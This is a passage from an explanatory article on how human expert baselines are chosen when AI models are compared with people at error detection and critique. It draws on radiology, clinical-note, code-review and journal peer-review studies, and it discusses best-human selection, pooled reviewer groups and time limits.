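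The residents and attending radiologists had almost the same average precision, about 88%, because the attending radiologists raised slightly more false alarms but also found many more errors. The senior radiologists found the most errors and had the highest precision, about 94%. DeepSeek-R1's precision on this test was about 91%. When the researchers ran it on 800 ordinary reports, where errors were rarer, only 117 of its 207 alarms were correct. The 12 radiologists did not do that task, so the comparison with people applies only to the test set, in which half the reports had errors.

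The mix of errors also affected the result. When prompted without examples, DeepSeek-R1 caught 17 of the 18 left–right errors, while the two senior radiologists in the group it was compared with caught 15 and 14. But it caught only 2 of the 8 wrongly inserted words, while the seniors caught 6 and 7. These numbers are small, but they suggest the seniors' lead would have grown on a test with fewer left–right errors.

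People with the same job title can perform very differently from one study to another, so "better than a radiologist" could mean better than one who finds a third of the errors or one who finds nearly all of them. German residents found 80% of the errors and Chinese residents 45%, probably because the reports, the errors and the hospitals all differed. Shen and colleagues also cite an experiment on head scan reports in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, found 89% of the factual errors and the radiologists found between 33% and 69%.

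Researchers sometimes assume how well experts would do instead of testing them. Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, made 1,024 flawed versions of radiology reports. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, detected an error in 66.5% of them. It did worst on physical impossibilities, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain, and missed more than half of these in every type of scan. The researchers write that any radiologist would recognise the metal calcifications immediately, which may be true, but no radiologist took the test. Two of the residents in Shen and colleagues' study missed most of the left-right confusions, which also look obvious once pointed out.

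### Two doctors and the MEDEC benchmark

Finding errors in a patient's notes can require more medical knowledge than finding errors in the wording of a report. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of 3,848 clinical texts, each either correct or containing one medical error. In one example, a young man loses consciousness while pitching in a baseball game. The examination points to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, but the diagnosis in the note is aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. Two doctors reviewed 569 of the 925 notes in the test set, and both corrected this one.

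The researchers concluded that doctors still outperformed the models. This holds for the first column below, which shows how often each correctly decided whether a note contained an error. The second column shows how often they also identified the right sentence.

| | Correct about whether there is an error | Identified the right sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 79.6% | 65.9% |
| Doctor 2 | 71.6% | 66.8% |
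| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 70.2% | 65.6% |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 67.5% | 61.4% |

Identifying the sentence that contains the error is closer to writing a critique, because a critique has to say what is wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already within about a point of both doctors on that measure in 2024.

On recall alone, o1-preview beat the doctors by a wide margin, but it also raised many false alarms. In the four most common categories of error, it recognised between 93% and 97% of the flawed notes, while the doctors recognised between 69% and 83%. Across all categories, o1-preview correctly flagged 452 of the 475 flawed notes. It was right about 624 notes in total, so it passed only 172 of the 450 correct ones and wrongly flagged the other 278, or 62%.

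The two doctors also had different strengths. Some of the benchmark's notes come from medical exam questions and others from real records at three hospital systems. On the exam-style notes, Doctor 1 correctly judged whether there was an error 81% of the time and Doctor 2 69%. On the hospital notes they scored 76% and 77%, but Doctor 2 identified the right sentence in 71% of those notes and Doctor 1 in 42%. The paper describes them only as medical doctors, so it is unclear whether specialty, years of practice or something else explains the difference.

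Sometimes both doctors missed the intended error. One note describes a woman with heartburn, weakness and signs of anaemia. According to the benchmark, the error is that her doctor orders a stool test when she needs an endoscopy, an examination of the digestive tract with a camera. Doctor 2 marked the note as correct. Doctor 1 objected instead that nobody had followed up an earlier cervical biopsy. This may well be a sensible criticism, but it didn't match the reference answer. An expert can lose points this way for knowing more than the people who inserted the errors.

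Newer models did not automatically do better. Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026, *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*) found that GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 66.9% on the first measure with the benchmark's original instructions, lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from the year before. GPT-5's score rose to 78.5% after a program repeatedly rewrote the instructions, using the model's mistakes on training notes from the same benchmark.

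This is seven points above Doctor 2 and one point below Doctor 1, although Myles and colleagues describe it as approaching the performance of doctors. On the exam-style notes, GPT-5 with the improved instructions matched Doctor 1. On the hospital notes it scored 73%, three or four points below both doctors, but with so few notes a gap that small could be chance. The paper mentions no comparable practice for the doctors.

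*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) later included MEDEC in a suite of 30 medical benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.1 did best on the tasks with checkable answers, but the ranking does not include doctors.

When work has a definite right answer, the strongest models now catch so many errors that experts could do only slightly better. *MedPhysBench* (November 2026) tests whether models can check a colleague's calculations in medical physics. Five of the twelve models caught at least 96.7% of the inserted errors and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the correct work, so an expert could beat their recall by at most 3.3 percentage points. However, most of the errors were large, and a calculation is easier to check than a diagnosis.

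### Reviewers who know the code or the field

Professional code reviewers have another kind of expertise, familiarity with a particular program. For *Fine-Tuning Multilingual Language Models for Code Review*, Begolli, Aksoy and Neider (2025) worked with Lovion, a German company that makes software for managing infrastructure networks. They trained three models on C# code, partly from the company's own projects, and compared them with human reviewers. The models were useful for routine and repetitive reviews, but people remained better at reviewing changes that were complex or depended on context.

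Suppose a programmer changes a function to return distances in metres instead of kilometres. The new function works correctly, but a reviewer who has worked on the program for two years remembers that the billing module also uses it and still treats its results as kilometres. A more senior engineer who joined last week doesn't know this, and a model that sees only the changed lines isn't given this information. The first reviewer's advantage comes from knowing the program, not from being a better programmer.

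The result is a poor guide to current models, since the largest model Begolli and colleagues trained had only about 8 billion parameters. Modern coding agents can also search the rest of the program for the billing module. But some of what an experienced reviewer knows isn't written down anywhere, such as why the team abandoned an earlier design. The scientists described a similar gap when they complained that AI reviewers treated normal practice in their field as a defect.

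Among comparisons that use scientific papers, *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) matches experts to the subject most carefully. It covers 24 papers on whether a virus related to one that causes mammary tumours in mice causes breast cancer in people. Seven specialists from the University of the Witwatersrand, in fields such as oncology, virology and pathology, filled in a long questionnaire about the papers. Each paper went to three of them, chosen for their training and research interests. Four models from 2025 filled in the same questionnaire.

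The researchers counted a model as behaving like another expert if adding its answers to the experts' answers did not lower the overall level of agreement. GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano passed this test on the structured questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 models were too lenient, and often accepted that a paper had met a criterion for showing that the virus causes cancer when the experts did not.

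Agreement with experts is a reasonable measure of whether a model can replace one, but it can't show that the model is better. If all three experts overlook a flaw and the model notices it, the model's answer counts as a disagreement. At least two of the three experts chose the same answer on 92% of the multiple-choice questions, so there was usually a majority answer to compare the model's with, but that answer could be wrong.

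The experts also did not answer the questions closest to critique. The researchers gave the more factual questions, including whether a paper contradicted itself, to a single trainee with a background in biostatistics, and then discussed the contradictions as a team. The models made their most persistent mistakes on contradictions and weaknesses in method. The experts had no error rate to compare with, so the study can't show whether they would have done better. "Matches domain experts" therefore applies to the structured appraisal questions and leaves out much of a good critic's work.

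In the comparison on papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, GPT-5.2 beat the best human reviewer on one measure and lost on another. This comparison is more informative about critiques because the experts wrote full reviews.

### What makes someone an expert

Researchers have used at least four criteria for expertise: a credential, years of work, measured skill, and knowledge of the particular subject or program. These criteria often select different people.

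Asking people whether they are experts is the weakest test of expertise. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, had 73 people read Reddit comments and decide whether the word "they" referred to a group, to any person of some type, or to one specific person. The task was labelling rather than critique, but the study compares several ways of finding skilled people. Crowdworkers who said they had skills in "English language" were correct 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who made no such claim.

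Hartmann suspects that the platform's label was too vague to pick out people who had studied linguistics. Seven local students who had done well in linguistics classes also took part in the study and scored 80.8%, even though English was their second language and the crowdworkers were native speakers. With only seven students, the difference was not statistically significant. Two of the students had also taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which is close to the subject of the test.

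The difference of about 12 points, if real, is nearly as large as the 15 points by which a professional would have had to beat the crowdworkers to match SAFE. Choosing better people could plausibly remove an advantage of that size. It would not have been enough against the best model here, Kimi K3, which scored 94.5%, a score only one of the 73 people beat.

Years of experience are easy to verify but can be a weak guide to how well someone reviews code. In a 2013 experiment, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known security holes. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not reliably more accurate or effective.

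Developers in that experiment who reported more real holes also tended to report more false ones. The CriticGPT researchers saw the same pattern in their models. Part of the difference in recall between two people may therefore come from how readily they report a suspicion rather than how much they know. A study that selects its experts by recall alone may end up with the reviewers who report the most problems, real or not.

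Practice at the specific task may matter more than total experience. In another experiment, 146 participants, most of them software developers, reviewed code that failed to check its input properly. Whether they noticed the problem was related to how often they reviewed code and how much attention they paid to security in their own programming. Many still missed it after the researchers prompted them to look again.

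Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, studied 306 reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* over four years, using editors' ratings of their 2,856 reviews on a scale from 1 to 5. Academic rank, formal training in critical appraisal and having led a funded research project did not predict better reviews. Working at a university hospital weakly predicted them. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable review, a statistical model that combined all the information about the reviewers picked the acceptable one only 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

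All of Callaham and Tercier's reviewers were experienced, and the journal stops using people who regularly write poor reviews, so the ones who remained were fairly similar. Editors rated only 7% of the reviews as unsatisfactory. The study shows that a professor's review is hard to tell from a less senior colleague's, but it doesn't show that expertise is worthless or that a crowdworker could have written either review. Radiology residents, by contrast, are still learning the job, which may be why rank made such a difference in the Chinese study.

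Measured skill is the best of these tests, provided researchers measure it separately from the comparison with the model. Hartmann also calculated a score for "performance-selected" people by removing those who did very badly on certain items and keeping the most accurate half of the rest. They averaged 78.5%, but lucky guesses inflate that score because the same answers were used to select people and to score them. It is fairer to choose the best reviewers on one set of work and compare them with the model on a second set. The same applies to models if researchers try several and report the best.

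### Errors that experts miss

Senior radiologists had higher recall than residents, by 9 points in the German study and 36 in the Chinese one. In both studies, though, a careful reader could find many of the errors by comparing one part of a report with another. Flaws in the design of a medical study are harder to find, and experienced reviewers miss most of them.

The best-known evidence is the *BMJ* experiment reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), in which reviewers found an average of 29% to 33% of the major errors. The experiment tested whether training helps. The researchers randomly assigned 607 of the journal's reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-taught package or no training, and sent all of them the same three papers during the trial.

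Training had only a slight effect, and it didn't last. According to a summary by ASAPbio, which promotes peer review reform, both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the untrained group soon after training, but the advantage had disappeared six months later. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* attributes the improvement to the self-taught package alone, and also describes it as temporary. A wider analysis of four trials with 616 reviewers, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, found no effect of training on review quality, though the trials' results were inconsistent and the estimate was imprecise.

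Some reviewers may have noticed more errors than they wrote down. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, described a similar test in which none of 300 reviewers found more than five of eight errors. One of those reviewers replied in a letter to Times Higher Education. The reviewer had chosen to stop after listing three fatal flaws, told the journal that the paper was unpublishable, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list.

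Stopping early can't fully explain the low scores. If it were the main cause, reviewers who recommended rejection should have reported fewer errors than the others, because they had the most reason to stop. Schroter and colleagues found the opposite. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed that its method of assigning patients to treatments was biased, the error reviewers caught most often, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. Reviewers who thought a paper might be publishable had no reason to keep quiet about a flaw like that, so most of them had probably missed it.

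Matching experts isn't difficult when they miss this much. GPT-4, a model from 2023, found 7 of 13 errors that Liu and Shah had inserted into research papers and missed the other six. *The role of large language models in the peer-review process* describes this result as comparable to human reviewers. The same article cites another test, on 15 short medical articles, in which GPT-4 had trouble with major problems and focused too much on typing errors.

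## Should the model be compared with the average human, the best one or a group?

Journals usually ask several experts to review a paper, and the experts differ in what they notice and in how good their reviews are. Researchers who compare a model with these experts can use the average reviewer, the best one, the worst one, or all the reviewers' findings combined as the baseline. With the same set of reviews, a model can beat some of these baselines and lose to others.

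### One dataset, several verdicts

The clearest case is the May 2026 study by Kim and colleagues, which compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*. These journals publish the reviewers' reports on some papers, and the researchers collected the first-round reports of up to three reviewers per paper. They had three AI reviewers, based on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, review the same version of each manuscript. They divided the human reviews into single criticisms to match the AI reviews, which already came in that form. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating the 2,960 criticisms.

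For each criticism, the scientist first decided whether the main point was correct and clearly stated. If it was, the scientist rated the criticism as significant, marginally significant (a typing error, for example) or not significant. If the criticism was at least marginally significant, the scientist also decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. Kim and colleagues call a criticism "fully positive" if it was correct, rated significant and supported by enough evidence.

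After rating all the criticisms of a paper, the scientist named the paper's best and worst human reviewers and marked which AI reviews were at least as good as each.

| | Top-rated human | Lowest-rated human | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully positive criticisms | 48.2% | 36.2% | 60.0% |
| Correct criticisms | 92.3% | 79.1% | 86.2% |
| Papers where GPT-5.2's whole review was at least as good | 48.6% | 73.4% | – |

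GPT-5.2 beats the best human reviewer in the first row but loses in the second. It beats the lowest-rated human in all three rows, although its lead in correctness is small enough that it could be due to chance.

The result for whole reviews, which looks like a draw with the top-rated human, slightly overstates GPT-5.2's performance because it counts ties as successes. The scientists judged that the AI review matched or exceeded the top-rated human's on 48.6% of papers and that the human's was strictly better on the other 51.4%. GPT-5.2's review was strictly better on at most 48.6% of papers, and on fewer if there were many ties.

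GPT-5.2 and the top-rated humans rank differently in the two rows of percentages because their criticisms differed in significance. GPT-5.2 made more mistakes, but 68% of its correct criticisms got the top rating for significance, compared with 53% of the humans'.

Kim and colleagues don't give a score for the average human, but another part of their study allows a rough estimate. On the 53 papers with three human and three AI reviews, the three humans together wrote an average of 25.8 criticisms per paper. Of these, 14.6 were not fully positive, which leaves 11.2 (43%) that were. GPT-5.2's lead is therefore about 17 points over the average reviewer, compared with 12 over the top-rated one and 24 over the lowest-rated.

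For the other two models, the result depends on which human they are compared with. Claude Opus 4.5 (53.1% fully positive) and Gemini 3.0 Pro (50.2%) clearly beat the lowest-rated human, but their small leads over the top-rated human could be due to chance.

Many comparisons use ordinary reviewers as the baseline without pointing this out. The AI conference AAAI added an AI review to every main-track submission in 2026 and surveyed authors, reviewers and organisers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that respondents preferred the AI reviews to the human ones for technical accuracy and research suggestions. This result is useful to a conference that relies on ordinary reviewers, but it doesn't show that the AI reviews were better than the best human review of each paper.

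### Short lists and long lists

Kim and colleagues told the AI reviewers to write at most five criticisms per paper, and the AI reviewers averaged 4.2. The human reviewers had no such limit and averaged 8.8, though one wrote 72.

The researchers describe the limit as a stricter bar for the AI. That is true if the score is the number of good criticisms, but the limit may make the bar easier to clear if the score is the share of criticisms that are good. Suppose a human reviewer makes five serious points and five small corrections. All ten are right, but only 50% are fully positive. If the reviewer deletes the small corrections, the score rises to 100%, but the author gets less help. The AI reviewers were told to leave out minor issues and put the most significant criticism first. The human reviewers were writing for a journal and had no reason to leave out minor issues such as an unlabelled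 axis.

Counting the good criticisms reverses the headline result. The top-rated humans' criticisms earned 544 fully positive ratings and GPT-5.2's earned 259, including both sets of ratings where two scientists rated the same paper. The top-rated humans therefore gave authors about twice as many good criticisms as GPT-5.2, but also many more that were minor or wrong.

CMU Paper Reviewer's *Expert Annotation Study*, a summary on the website of the team's own reviewing tool, concludes that AI reviewers "raise more issues". In this experiment they raised fewer issues, but a higher share of them were significant.

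It is unclear how GPT-5.2 would have done without the limit. GPT-5.4's results improved when its limit rose to fifteen criticisms and it wrote 7.4 on average instead of 3.6, which suggests the lower limit had held it back. But the judge in that test was another AI model, which the researchers found to be lenient about significance.

Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, compared GPT-5's reviews with human reviews of 50 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and 31 from *Nature Communications*. GPT-5's reviews contained a median of 36 separate points, and the human reviews a median of 11. For each paper, the researchers pooled the weaknesses that the human reviewers had raised and measured how many of them a single review covered. When they scored a human review, they left that review out of the pool.

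GPT-5 covered 52% of the pooled weaknesses at ICLR, and a human reviewer covered 27%. For *Nature Communications*, the figures were 33% and 14%. When the researchers cut each review to the number of weaknesses that one human reviewer typically raised on that paper, GPT-5's lead almost disappeared.

This study uses the human group as the answer key, so the group would score 100% by definition and no model could beat it. The figures compare how well GPT-5 and one human reproduce what other humans said.

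### Picking the best human afterwards

The human who scores best may only have been lucky. Suppose three equally skilled reviewers each check a program with ten flaws, and each has a 40% chance of finding any given flaw. Each finds four on average. On one program, though, they might find three, four and six, and researchers who choose the best reviewer from those results will report a score of six.

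To find how well the chosen reviewer does on average, let *F(k)* be the probability that one reviewer finds at most *k* flaws. All three find at most *k* with probability *F(k)*³, so the average score of the best one is

*[1 − F(0)³] + [1 − F(1)³] + … + [1 − F(9)³] ≈ 5.3*

The "best" of three equally good reviewers seems to find 53% of the flaws, and the "worst" only 27%. A model that reliably finds six of the ten flaws is much better than any of the three, but the "best" reviewer will still equal or beat it on 42% of programs.

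A longer test reduces the problem because luck affects each score less. With 100 flaws instead of ten, the best of the three would average about 44%. The radiology study by Gertz and colleagues used 150 errors. The best of its six radiologists found 94.7% of them, according to RSNA, which is too far above the group's average of 83% for luck to be a likely explanation.

Kim and colleagues' study is long, but the scientists chose the best reviewer separately for each paper. If researchers do that in the example above, the chosen reviewer's average stays at 5.3 however many programs they use. The inflation in the real study is probably smaller, because the reviewers weren't equally skilled and the scientists chose by overall quality, not by the number of fully positive criticisms. But the same scientist rated the criticisms and chose the best reviewer. A scientist who rated one reviewer's comments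 a little too generously would be more likely to choose that reviewer, and those ratings would then raise the top-rated human's score.

When the same ratings are used both to pick the best and lowest-rated human reviewers and to score them, any luck in those ratings helps the best reviewer and hurts the lowest-rated one. This makes GPT-5.2's win over the best reviewer on fully positive criticisms more impressive, its loss on correctness less certain, and its wins over the lowest-rated reviewer less impressive. A cleaner test would use one scientist's ratings to choose the best reviewer and another's for the scores. The researchers could do this with the 27 papers that two scientists rated independently.

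For those 27 papers, the ratings also depended on the rater. Two scientists agreed on correctness for 85.8% of criticisms, on evidence for 88.0%, and on significance, which had three levels, for only 59.9%.

The agreement on correctness is less reassuring than it looks, because the scientists judged most criticisms to be correct. If each of them had marked a random 89% as correct, they would still have agreed on

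*0.89² + 0.11² = 80%*

of the criticisms. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that subtracts chance agreement calculated in this way, is 0.28 for correctness, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kim and colleagues rely on a different statistic, Gwet's AC1, which assumes much less chance agreement when most ratings fall in one category. It comes to 0.82. The two statistics are compatible: the scientists agreed that most criticisms were correct, but often disagreed about which ones were wrong.

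Significance matters most for the headline result because GPT-5.2's lead depends on it, but both statistics for significance are modest (0.31 and 0.44). One disagreement illustrates why. Claude Opus 4.5, as a reviewer, criticised an ecology paper for making global projections from models whose main variables explained only 5% to 36% of the variation. The numbers were right, but the ecologist who rated the comment thought 36% was impressive for ecology.

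Random disagreement of this kind would tend to hide a difference between humans and AI, but a bias shared by the scientists could create one. The scientists were not blinded to whether a reviewer was human or AI, since the AI comments had a distinctive format and the final survey labelled the reviewers.

Reports on other kinds of test seldom explain their choice of human score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to justify the human figure briefly if it is neither the mean nor the same statistic as the model's.

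### What three reviewers find together

Since journals use several reviewers, a model that replaces all of them has to match what they find as a group. Take three reviewers who each find a particular flaw with probability 0.40. If their chances are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so the group finds it with probability

*1 − 0.216 = 0.784*

A model that finds 60% of flaws beats each reviewer by 20 points and loses to the group by 18.

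The group's advantage depends on the reviewers missing different flaws, but they often miss the same ones because some flaws are hard for everyone. Suppose half the flaws are easy, and each reviewer finds those 75% of the time, while the other half are hard, and each reviewer finds those 5% of the time. Each reviewer finds 40% of the flaws overall, but a group of three finds 98% of the easy flaws and only 14% of the hard ones.

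| How the reviewers' misses are related | One reviewer | Group of three | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | 78% | 60% |
| Half the flaws easy, half hard | 40% | 56% | 60% |
| All three miss the same flaws | 40% | 40% | 60% |

To tell whether the model would beat the reviewers as a group, researchers need to know which flaws each reviewer found, not just the average individual score.

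False complaints also add up, probably faster than real ones, because people rarely invent the same flaw. Suppose a text has ten flaws, and each of three reviewers reports four of them plus two false ones. Each reviewer's precision is 4 out of 6, or 67%. Together, they give the author up to six false complaints to check instead of two. If they work independently, they find 7.8 real flaws on average, and precision can fall to 57%. If they all find the same four flaws, it can fall to 40%.

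Researchers can remove most of the false complaints by counting only flaws that at least two of the three reviewers report. But the group then finds each flaw with probability

*3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352*

which is lower than for one reviewer alone. A "pooled human" score of 78% and one of 35% can therefore come from the same three people, depending on the pooling rule.

Real reviewers of the same paper usually make different points. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) used a language model to list the problems raised in reviews of ICLR papers. For the 2026 conference, one review raised 7.2 problems on average, and three reviews of the same paper raised 19.9 different ones, compared with 21.6 if none had overlapped. The third review added 6.1 new problems. Nobody checked whether the problems were real, so some of this variety must be mistakes and matters of taste.

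In Kim and colleagues' study, only 34% of the criticisms made by a single human reviewer of a paper received fully positive ratings.

### Why another person may add more than another model

A fair comparison with a group of people might use a group of models. If one model finds 60% of flaws, three such models would together find about 94%, provided their misses were independent. But models seem to resemble one another more than people do.

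Kim and colleagues compared every criticism in one review with every criticism in the other reviews of the same paper. About 21% of pairs from two different AI reviewers made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with about 3% of pairs from two different human reviewers. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to do the matching and corrected for its error rate, measured on 164 pairs. None of those 164 pairs consisted of two human criticisms, so the 3% figure is less certain.

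The contrast also looks larger than it is because the AI reviews are short. If two reviewers make the same four points, 4 of the 16 possible pairs of points match (25%), but if they make the same nine points, only 9 of 81 match (11%). The overlap is more than twice as high with the shorter lists, even though the reviewers agree completely in both cases.

A more informative measure is the share of criticisms that no other reviewer in the group made. This was 45% in the groups of three human reviewers and 24% in the groups of three AI reviewers. The humans' criticisms overlapped less even though their lists were longer, which gave them more chances to overlap.

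Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found the same tendency with a different method. They generated AI reviews of 60 ICLR papers and measured how similar the texts were on a scale where 1 means the closest match. AI reviews of the same paper averaged 0.88, and human reviews averaged 0.81. This measure responds to wording as well as content, so it can't show on its own that the AI reviewers found the same flaws. But the contrast was stronger when they compared only the sections on weaknesses and questions.

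Kim and colleagues also calculated what would happen if AI reviewers replaced some of a paper's three human reviewers. These are averages per paper.

| Reviewers | Criticisms | Not fully positive | Fully positive and made by only one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 25.8 | 14.6 | 3.9 |
| Two humans, one AI | 21.4 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| One human, two AI | 17.1 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Three AI | 12.7 | 5.2 | 1.8 |

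Replacing one human reviewer with an AI did not lower the figure in the last column, and it left the author fewer poor criticisms to read. Replacing all three cut that figure by more than half. One AI reviewer adds points that the humans missed. Of the AI criticisms, 26% had no counterpart in any human review, and 82% of those were correct. A second and third AI reviewer mostly repeat the first.

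The last column understates how many serious flaws a group found when its reviewers agree, because it leaves out any flaw that more than one of them reports. Three humans made 11.2 fully positive criticisms per paper and three AI reviewers made 7.5. If exactly two reviewers made each shared criticism, the humans found roughly 7.6 different serious flaws per paper and the AI reviewers roughly 4.7. The humans still found more, though the limit of five criticisms per AI review accounts for some of the difference.

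GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human on the share of fully positive criticisms, but it could not have matched the human group on the number of serious flaws found. It wrote about four criticisms per paper, so even if each one had identified a serious flaw, it would have found fewer than the group's 7.6.

Human groups may be losing some of their advantage. Gusev measured overlap as the number of problems that two reviews share, divided by the number in whichever review raised fewer. Overlap rose from 12.0% at ICLR 2026 to 21.3% at ICLR 2027, and the number of new problems added by a third review fell from 6.1 to 5.5. Two reviews that a detector flagged as written or edited by AI overlapped by 4.5 points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%, perhaps because the detector misses some AI use. Researchers who use recent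 conference reviews as their human group may therefore be comparing their model partly with other models.

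## How much does the result depend on the time people get?

A reviewer will usually find fewer flaws in ten minutes than in two hours, so whether a model beats that reviewer can depend on how much time the researchers allow. But extra time helps only with flaws the reviewer can recognise. Most studies give one figure for review time, if any, and it is often unclear whether a longer review would have changed the result.

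### Time allowed, time spent and time needed

The time researchers allow can differ from the time people spend, and both can differ from the time people would need to find everything they are able to find. Suppose researchers allow two hours per program, the reviewers stop after 25 minutes, and a thorough review would take 90. If the researchers report only the two-hour limit, the human baseline will sound much stronger than it was.

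OpenAI's labelers had no time limit when they looked for flaws in misleading summaries, but they may not have worked for long. In the CriticGPT study, the median time spent on a critique was fifty minutes, which doesn't show whether people who took longer found more bugs.

Researchers sometimes adjust the work to fit the time limit. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners who reviewed four Python files, with up to ten minutes for each. To fit the limit, they shortened the original files to an average of 77 lines, for example by removing code that depended on other files. This was reasonable for a study of how people read, but in a comparison with a model it would remove the flaws that a reviewer who knows the whole program is best placed to catch.

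The same experiment suggests that people can spend more time on code without reading it more closely. Khojah and colleagues labelled some passages as AI-generated, although people had written all of them. Participants looked at the labelled code for longer, by as much as 60% for one 25-line passage. But their eyes moved across it in jumps of about the same length, whereas shorter jumps would have suggested closer reading. The researchers had put faults into the files but did not score who found them, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra time helped.

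The time needed also depends on the person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people fixing problems in the code of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Criticising code is a different task from fixing it, but a reviewer also has to understand the code first, so a one-hour limit could be generous for someone who knows the code and far too short for someone who doesn't.

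The time a task needs is hard to measure when some people never succeed at it. Kwa and colleagues estimated the length of most of their tasks from successful attempts, but on the longer tasks only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Another day might have been enough for some of the other attempts, but the rest might have failed however long people had.

### A simple model of searching for flaws

A formula can separate slow searching from missing knowledge. It is only an illustration, and the numbers below don't come from any study. Suppose the share of flaws that a person has found after *t* minutes is

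*s(1 − e^(−kt))*

Here *s* is the share of the flaws that the person could ever recognise, and *k* is the speed of the search. With *k* = 0.02, the person finds about 2% of the remaining recognisable flaws each minute. Progress slows because fewer are left.

The table compares three reviewers. The expert could recognise 80% of the flaws. The novice searches at the same speed as the expert but could recognise only 50%. The fast novice could also recognise 50% but searches three times as fast.

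| Minutes | Expert (*s* = 0.8, *k* = 0.02) | Novice (*s* = 0.5, *k* = 0.02) | Fast novice (*s* = 0.5, *k* = 0.06) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 9% | 23% |
| 20 | 26% | 16% | 35% |
| 50 | 51% | 32% | 48% |
| 120 | 73% | 45% | 50% |

Now suppose a model finds 60% of the flaws. It beats all three reviewers at 50 minutes. The expert overtakes it after

*−ln(1 − 0.60/0.80) / 0.02 ≈ 69 minutes*

but neither novice ever does. More time makes up for haste, but it doesn't make up for missing knowledge.

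A short time limit can also make a novice look like the expert. The fast novice is ahead of the expert for the first 43 minutes, so researchers who choose their best reviewers with a 20-minute test would pick the novice. They might then conclude that even the best people can't match the model, or that expertise makes no difference to critiques.

If researchers record when a person finds each flaw, they can estimate where that person's score would level off. Say the person has found 30% of the flaws after half an hour and 45% after an hour. The second half hour produced half as much as the first. If that pattern continues, the total approaches

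*30 + 15 + 7.5 + … = 60%*

and a model that finds 70% would stay ahead however long the person worked.

Such estimates are probably too low, because real flaws differ in difficulty. People find the easy ones early and then keep finding hard ones slowly for longer than the formula predicts. They are also very uncertain if the program has only ten flaws, since finding one more or one fewer changes the score by ten points.

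The formula also treats knowledge as fixed, although people can learn during a review. A reviewer who has never used a library can learn to recognise some of its bugs by spending an hour with its manual. But manuals were not always enough for the CriticGPT contractors.

### Do people who read more slowly find more?

Software engineers have studied reading speed for decades because companies want to know how much code a person can usefully review in a day. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, an article by a vendor of review software, reports that the number of defects found per line fell sharply when people reviewed more than 200 lines at once. In industrial figures on speed, reviewers found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of the cases where they read more than 450 lines an hour.

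These figures don't prove that reading slowly helps reviewers find bugs. A reviewer who finds many bugs has to stop and write each one up, which slows the review. Careful programmers may also write clean code that others can read quickly.

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, dealt with some of these problems. They analysed two sets of programs (371 and 246) from developers who followed the Personal Software Process, which requires developers to review their own work. Review speed was still related to the share of defects removed after they controlled for other factors, including the developers' ability. This is better evidence than the raw industrial figures, although people who review their own code already know what it is supposed to do.

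The inspection figures give a rough test of whether the people in a comparison were rushed. A participant in the eye-tracking experiment who used all ten minutes on a 77-line file read at 462 lines an hour, slightly above the speed beyond which reviewers tended to find fewer defects. A contractor who spent fifty minutes on a 40-line program, a plausible length for the CriticGPT study, would have worked at 48 lines an hour.

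By that standard the contractors had plenty of time. They spent some of it running the code and writing the critique, and the inserted bugs were subtler than ordinary ones, so the two speeds are not strictly comparable. But given a tenfold difference, hurried reading probably doesn't explain much of their shortfall. It seems more likely that many of them stopped looking once they had found something to report, or didn't recognise the remaining bugs as bugs, and a longer limit would not have helped with either.

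Some people who check AI answers for a living have far less time. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* relays a Bloomberg investigation of contract workers who sometimes had as little as three minutes to review an answer from Google's chatbot Bard. In the illustration above, even the expert finds less than 5% of the flaws in that time. If a model beat these raters, Google would learn that it could improve on its rating process, but very little about what the same people could have noticed in an hour.

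### Twenty minutes with contest code

A time limit can also determine how difficult a test has to be. McAleese and colleagues encountered this in their experiment with contest programs, where critiques did not significantly help contractors tell working solutions from failing ones.

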